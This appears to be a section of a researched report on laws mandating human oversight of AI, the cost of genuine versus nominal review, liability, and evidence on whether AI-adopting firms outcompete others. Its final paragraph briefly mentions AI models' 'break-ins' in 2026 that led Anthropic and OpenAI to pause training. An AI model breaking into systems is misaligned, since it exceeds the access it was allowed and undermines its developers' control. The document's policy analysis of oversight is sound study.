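Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI* reports that the state's union federation backed it and a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, partly because it treated independent contractors like employees. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that Newsom called the bill's restrictions "overly broad". The 2026 law leaves out contractors, hiring and promotion, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the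 Workplace*.

Professional licensing also protects human control, by keeping out firms that have no licensed staff. If only licensed professionals may prescribe drugs, a company can't open a clinic where software alone prescribes them. California has now extended this protection. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* describes a law that stops hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment. Another law stops lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, entirely to AI, according to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*.

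### Fuel attendants, train crews and the second pilot

These laws are too new to show how long a mandate can last, but older laws have for decades kept people in jobs that technology could do. New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949. By the usual account, a station owner named Irving Reingold let drivers fill their own tanks and charged about three cents a gallon less than his rivals, who persuaded the legislature to stop him. Oregon followed in 1951. Both states cited the danger of fire, though drivers elsewhere have long filled their own tanks and such fires are rare.

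The economists Ronald Johnson and Charles Romeo estimated in 2000 that bans on self-service petrol raised prices by roughly three to five cents a gallon. This is consistent with customers paying most of the cost of a mandate. Many customers don't seem to mind, since about three-quarters of New Jersey residents said in a 2022 Rutgers-Eagleton poll that they preferred to have someone else pump their petrol.

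Oregon first loosened its ban on self-service gasoline in rural areas, then in 2023 let stations in its more populous counties open up to half of their pumps to self-service. Short-staffed station owners had asked for the change, and a union opposed it. Stations must charge the same price at both kinds of pump, so drivers can't save money by choosing self-service. New Jersey kept its ban. These bans show only how long a law can protect a job, since attendants don't review or approve anything.

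Train crews are more relevant to human control, because a second person can notice the driver's mistakes. The US Federal Railroad Administration proposed a two-person minimum in 2016, withdrew the proposal in 2019 under a new president, and adopted a rule in 2024 under another. It conceded in 2016 that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less dangerous. Unions supported the rule, but railway companies opposed it, arguing that it would put them at a disadvantage to trucks.

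In the best-known accident, an unattended oil train rolled into the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic in 2013 and killed 47 people. The train had a one-person crew, but investigators couldn't conclude that a second person would have prevented the disaster. Canada nevertheless required at least two people on trains carrying dangerous goods.

Airliners once carried a third crew member, the flight engineer, who watched the engines and fuel. Pilots' unions fought to keep three people in the cockpit, but in 1981 a US presidential task force found that new aircraft could fly safely with two. Flight engineers then disappeared as airlines replaced older planes.

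The second pilot has lasted longer. Aircraft makers have explored flying with one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. In 2025, a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency found that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as current practice, given problems such as a pilot falling ill or asleep, and the agency did not proceed. Pilots' unions also oppose the idea. In aviation, those who want to remove the second pilot must prove that doing so is safe, whereas New Jersey's attendants have kept their jobs for more than 75 years without much evidence either way. We therefore can't infer from a rule's survival that the person it protects is useful, because organised supporters may be enough to keep the rule in place.

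### A person who signs without judging

A law requiring human control removes the cost gap between firms only if they must all provide the same quality of control. Suppose one insurer pays $1 a claim for reviewers who read the file and prevent 40 cents in wrong payments. Its rival pays 10 cents a claim for a clerk who clicks "approve" and prevents nothing. If the law accepts both, the first insurer's net cost is 50 cents a claim higher. Without the law, the rival would employ nobody and the gap would be 60 cents, so the law removes only a sixth of the first insurer's disadvantage. Competition can still eliminate careful review, even though a person approves every claim.

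California's law lets the person who corroborates a dismissal use the same data that produced the software's output. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that flags an employee for chronic absence when she is on protected leave. Her personnel file would reveal the mistake, but a manager who only rechecked the timecards the software used might confirm it.

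In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies and found that 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by machines. A nominal human role can be enough to avoid such a restriction. Another 14 relied on human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

Green's deeper objection is that people often oversee algorithms badly even when they try. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, which led to more detention and, in some studies, harsher treatment of Black defendants. Training reduced automation bias but didn't eliminate it. Green also argues that oversight policies make faulty systems look safe and leave frontline staff to take the blame.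 After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, though his department had chosen to use the system.

Green acknowledges that some evidence points the other way. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Most of Green's examples also involve predictions about people that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A claims reviewer, by contrast, can often check whether a repair bill matches the damage. Still, Green makes a strong case for requiring evidence that oversight works before relying on it.

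### Testing the reviewers

Green proposes that, before using an algorithm, public agencies should have to justify it in writing, show by experiment that people can oversee it, and win public approval. A private insurer is unlikely to seek public approval for its claims software, but a regulator could ask it to show by experiment that people can oversee the software.

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that tests under the AI Act will fall somewhere between checklists and experiments. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether reviewers have been trained and have a button to override the system. In an experiment, reviewers would monitor a system for a set time while the auditor counted how many bad outputs they caught. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also focuses on results, defining oversight as effective if it makes harm rarer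 or less severe.

Override rates are easier to collect. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a compliance checklist for hiring software, asks how a firm logs its overrides. A reviewer who never overrides anything may not be reading the files. But the rate alone can mislead. If 20 of 1,000 settlements are wrong, a careful reviewer might override exactly those 20, while another could override 20 at random and catch an average of 0.4 errors. Both would have an override rate of 2%. A legal minimum rate would make things worse, because staff could meet it by rejecting good settlements.

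An auditor could instead plant 20 settlements known to be wrong. A clerk who approves everything would catch none, while a reviewer who normally catches 80% of errors would almost never catch fewer than ten. The test would have to resemble ordinary work, because reviewers who recognised it might read more carefully than usual.

Passing such a test costs money. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers on known errors and ensuring that overriding the system doesn't hurt their careers when managers set targets for speed. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers to keep them attentive. Green notes that people can do better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's answer, though this takes longer. If a checklist satisfies the law, a firm that does all this is at a disadvantage.

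Penalties also have to exceed what a firm saves by cheating. An insurer that settles a million claims a year and saves 50 cents on each by using a clerk gains $500,000 a year. If auditors test it once every four years and always detect the problem, the fine has to exceed $2 million. The AI Act's fines for breaching oversight duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, which is enough to deter that insurer. California's civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper check of a dismissal takes $120 of a manager's time, that penalty alone deters cheating only if the chance of getting caught is above 24%. Courts can add punitive damages and legal fees. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows earlier drafts that would have let workers themselves sue for damages, but legislators removed that provision.

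### Making firms pay for harm instead

Liability changes the net cost of keeping humans in control by making a firm pay for the harm it causes, and lets the firm choose how to prevent that harm.

The payments may have to be large. Suppose an insurer's software wrongly refuses one claim in 2,000, each wrongly refused claim is worth $5,000, and a reviewer who costs $1 per claim would catch every mistake. Correcting one mistake costs the insurer $2,000 in reviewers' wages plus the $5,000 it should have paid. If only a quarter of the wronged customers sue and win, review saves the insurer money only when courts award each of them more than $28,000, far more than the $5,000 they were originally owed.

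Even then, the insurer would replace its reviewers if a cheaper automatic check caught the same mistakes. Customers would be just as well protected, but humans would no longer be in control. Liability is therefore the better tool for preventing harm at the lowest cost, but a mandate with real tests is better if people value human control for its own sake.

Liability also has gaps. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules will let people claim compensation for harm from defective software without proving that anyone was careless. The rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so they won't help a customer whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim. A firm also can't pay out more than it has. Unless the law requires it to buy insurance, a new company with $1 million in assets has little reason to prevent a $10 million accident, so it can undercut an established rival that has more to lose.

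## What AI adoption has shown so far about selection among firms

Many laws that would require human control over AI have not yet taken effect, so most firms can still choose how much human control to keep. If market selection were already happening, firms that use AI would be gaining market share, firms that don't would be closing sooner, and new firms built around AI would be taking customers from older ones. There is some evidence on each of these, but nearly all of it concerns whether a firm uses AI rather than how much control people keep over it. For example, an insurer whose software drafts every settlement counts as an adopter whether or not a person approves the drafts.

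### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a national sample of businesses about their use of AI. Until November 2025 it asked about AI in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A firm that used AI only for bookkeeping could therefore start answering yes without changing anything. Poleg's *Firms using AI* charts the series up to 23 August 2026 and marks the new question as a break, because the jump at that point isn't purely growth in adoption.

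On the new question, 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). The figure was higher when weighted by employment, at 32%, because large firms are more likely to use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of firms using AI between 17% and 20% from December to early May. By July the share had reached 22%, up four points in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

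Selection probably caused little of that rise. About a tenth of businesses close in an ordinary year, so roughly 7% would have closed in those eight months. For turnover alone to raise AI use by four points, the adoption rate among new firms would have to be about 60 percentage points higher than among the firms they replaced. The rise is much more likely to have come from existing firms starting to use AI, which is adaptation.

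Other surveys give very different figures, depending on whom they ask and what counts as using AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of their firms used AI. A Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 businesses that had taken part in the bank's training programme found that 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations (*AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, The Tribune, 2026). *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that "deep" adoption among America's largest listed companies rose from 1% in 2022 to 5.7% in 2025.

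Removing people from decisions seems to be rarer still. MH&L News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* describes a survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation in which half of small-business workers used AI at work. Of those who did, 64% used it mainly for tasks such as drafting and summarising, and only 6%, or about 3% of all the workers, used it to automate work with minimal human involvement. That figure could understate the loss of human control, because the survey left out people whose jobs software had already taken over. The survey also counted workers, not firms, so it doesn't give the share of firms that let AI make decisions alone.

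In the Goldman Sachs survey, 74% of owners who used AI had no formal policy on how employees should use it. In these firms, whether anyone checks the AI's work may depend on each employee's habits.

### Whether adopters gain market share

Firms that use AI tend to grow faster. In a survey described in PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 68% of small businesses that used AI frequently said their revenue had grown in 2025, compared with 37% of those that rarely or never used it. But PYMNTS warns that this doesn't show AI caused the growth. A growing business has more money to spend on new software.

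Firms that already have advantages also tend to adopt AI first. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) finds that size and digital infrastructure predict adoption among Danish firms, and *Firm Data on AI* finds that younger and more productive firms use AI more. Many of these firms might have outgrown their rivals even without adopting it.

The best-known earlier study, by Tania Babina and three co-authors, appeared in 2024 and covers American firms from 2010 to 2018, measuring their investment in AI by the skills on employees' résumés. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) summarises its finding that firms that invested in AI grew faster, mainly through new products, with the growth concentrated among larger firms. To account for better firms adopting AI first, Babina and her co-authors used some firms' existing hiring links with universities strong in AI research,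 which made AI specialists easier to hire for reasons that had little to do with the firm's prospects. The study predates today's AI systems, and growth from new products, such as a new kind of insurance policy, doesn't show that firms gain by dismissing human reviewers.

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found that AI at first made manufacturers less productive. They used Census surveys with data for 2017 and 2021, when AI in a factory meant things like cameras that detect defects. They dealt with the problem of better firms adopting first in three ways:

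- **Similar plants.** They compared plants with similar management, equipment, staff and other digital technology. A plant that used one standard deviation more AI was 1.3% less productive.
- **Available expertise.** Plants that didn't report a lack of AI expertise used more AI. If that expertise has no other effect on productivity, the extra AI use it led to shows what AI does. On this method, one standard deviation more AI reduced productivity by about 44%, but the estimate applies only to plants whose AI use depended on having the expertise, about 3% of the sample.
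- **The same firm over time.** Between 2012 and 2017, firms that adopted more AI became about 2% less productive per standard deviation.

The 44% figure is hard to generalise, and the assumption behind it could be wrong. But all three methods point to a loss. Stronger firms adopt more AI, so the usual bias would make AI look better than it is.

About half of the loss at older plants came from giving up management practices that had worked. Those plants became less likely to have ordinary workers review performance figures or know the production targets. This is one of the few measurements of people losing a part in running a firm after it adopts AI, and the firms did worse as a result, although these workers' role differed from that of a person who approves an AI system's decisions.

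The losses didn't last for every firm. Among those that survived to 2021, firms that had used more AI in 2017 grew faster afterwards. Each additional standard deviation of AI use was associated with about 0.5 percentage points more sales growth over the four years, or 0.12 points a year. Under the replicator equation, a gap of that size would take about 3,700 years to reduce the market share of firms with less AI from 90% to 10%. Heavy users and firms with no AI differ by more than one standard deviation, but even a growth gap five times as large would take more than 700 years.

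Younger firms gained more from adopting AI. Based on the coefficients that McElheran and colleagues report, the extra sales growth over four years was about 1.9% for a five-year-old firm and zero for a firm aged about 40. They warn that these longer-term estimates probably still overstate AI's benefits, because the estimates are less protected against the bias from better firms adopting first.

Evidence since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is mixed. Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, identified adopters among 13,331 companies from what executives said on earnings calls. After late 2022, adopters' employment grew more slowly and the revenue gap between them and other companies closed. Talking about AI is an imperfect sign of using it, since executives may mention it to please investors. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* found no significant link between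 deep adoption and revenue per employee.

Executives also disagree about AI's effects. In *Firm Data on AI*, nine in ten reported that it had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found gains in labour productivity that varied by sector. Both findings could be right if most firms have gained little and a few have gained a lot. Even if productivity rose on average, a firm would have no advantage over a rival that gained just as much.

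### Whether firms without AI close sooner

A study that follows only survivors can get the direction of selection wrong. Suppose 100 insurers adopt AI and 100 don't, and each sells $1 million of policies. Then 20 adopters close and the rest grow by 10%, while 10 non-adopters close and the rest grow by 2%. Adopters now sell $88 million in total, and non-adopters almost $92 million. The surviving adopters grew faster than the surviving non-adopters, but adopters as a group lost market share. In Canepa's *If AI doesn't kill your company, it will make it stronger*, McElheran acknowledges this danger, saying that "surviving this seems like part of the problem."

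*The Impact of Cloud Computing and AI on Industry Dynamics and Concentration* (Lu, Phillips and Yang, 2025) comes closer to measuring selection, using registration records for firms across China. In 2013 China relaxed restrictions on foreign computing providers, and the price of cloud computing fell sharply. The study compares industries that used AI heavily with other industries, before and after the price fell. Because the price fell for every firm at once, the comparison depends less on which firms chose to adopt AI.

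In industries that used more AI, medium and large firms became less likely to close and small firms became more likely to. The number of new firms didn't change, and a few large firms gained market share. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the cost of AI at the time, when a firm needed plenty of its own data and expensive specialists. A small insurer can now rent a capable system by the month, so the advantage of size may be smaller.

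This looks like selection, but not necessarily against firms without AI. The comparison is between industries, so some of the small firms that closed may have used AI. AI can also make a firm riskier. *From the firm- to the application-level* cites a French study which found that AI made firms' productivity growth more volatile, mainly among firms that bought AI rather than developing it. A firm with small reserves might not survive a bad year even if AI raised its average productivity.

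No study has yet compared closure rates or market shares between firms that keep more human control and firms that keep less, or counted how many firms bring reviewers back after removing them. There are individual stories. For example, McElheran and colleagues mention the payments company Klarna, which according to news reports replaced many employees with chatbots and then had to hire people again when quality fell, but we can't tell from one company how common this is.

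The missing study would be fairly simple to design. A survey could ask what share of an AI system's decisions a person approves before they take effect, and researchers could then follow the same firms' sales and closures through tax records. The earlier rough estimate was that a net control cost of 3% might raise the yearly closure rate from 10% to 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in one year, researchers would need about 3,800 firms with human control and as many without it. McElheran and colleagues had data on about 55,000 firms, so a large enough survey is possible, but there may not yet be enough firms without human control. Researchers would also have to account for the possibility that better-run firms remove their reviewers first.

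### New firms built around AI

AI seems to be encouraging people to start companies. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, ranked American industries by how much of their work resembles what people already ask Anthropic's Claude to do. After ChatGPT's release, startup formation rose by 20% in industries with more of this work, relative to the others. The new firms were smaller, but there were enough of them to raise total employment in new firms by 7%.

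*Firm Entry and AI Exposure* (Gallacher, 2026) finds a similar pattern in applications for the tax numbers that American employers need. Between October 2022 and March 2026, monthly applications rose by 46% in professional services and 7% in construction, which is much less exposed to AI. But they also rose by only 7% in finance and insurance, the most exposed sector, perhaps because a new insurer needs a licence and capital as well as software. Many applications never lead to a business with employees, and in the economy as a whole, the number of applications from businesses that planned to pay wages fell.

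Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, find that the startups built most completely around AI are 25% smaller than other startups of the same age and industry, with about 15% lower shares of managers and entry-level workers. Investors value them about as highly as the larger startups. We can't tell from the smaller number of managers whether anyone approves what the AI does, though a small team has fewer hours for checking.

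None of this shows that new firms are displacing old ones. A valuation reflects what investors expect a firm to earn in the future, and a startup can attract money for years without taking many customers from older firms. Even the 7% rise in employment is small relative to a whole industry. If new firms normally employ 3% of an industry's workers, a 7% rise would bring their share to 3.2%.

According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (2026), existing startups whose work was more exposed to AI cut staff within two quarters, mostly in junior roles, and then became more productive and grew faster. The "incumbent contraction" described in the abstract, which new firms offset, was this loss of jobs at firms that had adapted to AI, not the displacement of those firms.

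### Why more output need not win customers

In software development, a very large gain at one stage of production can shrink before it reaches a customer. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on the code-sharing website GitHub and compared those who took up AI tools with similar ones who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of changes programmers made by 40%. Adding AI agents that work with the programmer raised the total gain to 140%, and agents that work on their own raised it to 180%.

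MIT Sloan reports that the same programmers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. App stores received more new apps, but total app use didn't rise. People have limited time for apps, so a new app mostly has to take users from existing ones.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the work people still do between writing code and publishing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a standard production formula with equal weights, that gives

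output = (½a⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3),

where a is the AI's contribution and h is human effort, both starting at 1. If a rises by 180% to 2.8 and h stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited amount of AI work would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are my assumption, but the result is close to the 30% rise in releases.

If people are the bottleneck, a firm has a stronger reason to remove them as its AI improves, because each hour of human work holds up more output. But a low elasticity also means that the AI can't yet do their part of the job well. An insurer whose software drafts nearly three times as many settlements might be tempted to stop reviewing them, and any errors in the drafts would then go uncorrected.

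Firms may also fail to profit from AI because their rivals have it too. The consulting firm McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. This may be because the agents don't yet save much. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of companies that use ChatGPT Enterprise, warns against assuming that rapid adoption changes productivity immediately, because firms are still learning where AI fits into their work.

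Another explanation for flat profits among AI adopters is that competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers. If two insurers both cut the cost of handling a claim from $20 to $18 and lower their prices by $2, neither earns more or gains market share. But a third insurer that still spent $20 would lose profit or customers. Flat profits among adopters are therefore weak evidence against selection, and we would need to know how firms without AI were doing.

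Customers can also use AI instead of buying from a firm. In the PYMNTS survey, businesses that used AI often estimated that it saved them outside help worth 16% of revenue, but that they lost 7% of revenue to customers who did the work themselves with AI. But 23% of the small businesses said they had gained customers who wanted a person to do the work. These are owners' estimates, and Conlon and Schwardmann found no such preference when buyers spent their own money on computer games. Still, some businesses may have found a small market for human work.

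### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Competition can lead a company to loosen a limit on itself without any company closing. The clearest recent case is from February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause the development of its AI models if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

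This is anticipation, a form of adaptation, rather than market selection. Anthropic was responding to what it expected to happen if it paused and others didn't. It may have been right, but no leading AI company had gone out of business for keeping such a pledge.

People at Anthropic still decide whether to pause, so the change also isn't a loss of human control like that of an insurer that lets software pay claims alone. They dropped a commitment that limited their own choice and made their caution depend on how close their rivals are. If every AI company adopted the same rule, at most one could have a significant lead over all the others, so the rest would be free to continue without adequate safeguards.

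Competition didn't rule out every pause. Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their training after their models' break-ins later in 2026, but only for days or weeks. Anthropic's old pledge could have required it to wait until its safeguards were ready, however long that took and however far ahead its competitors got.
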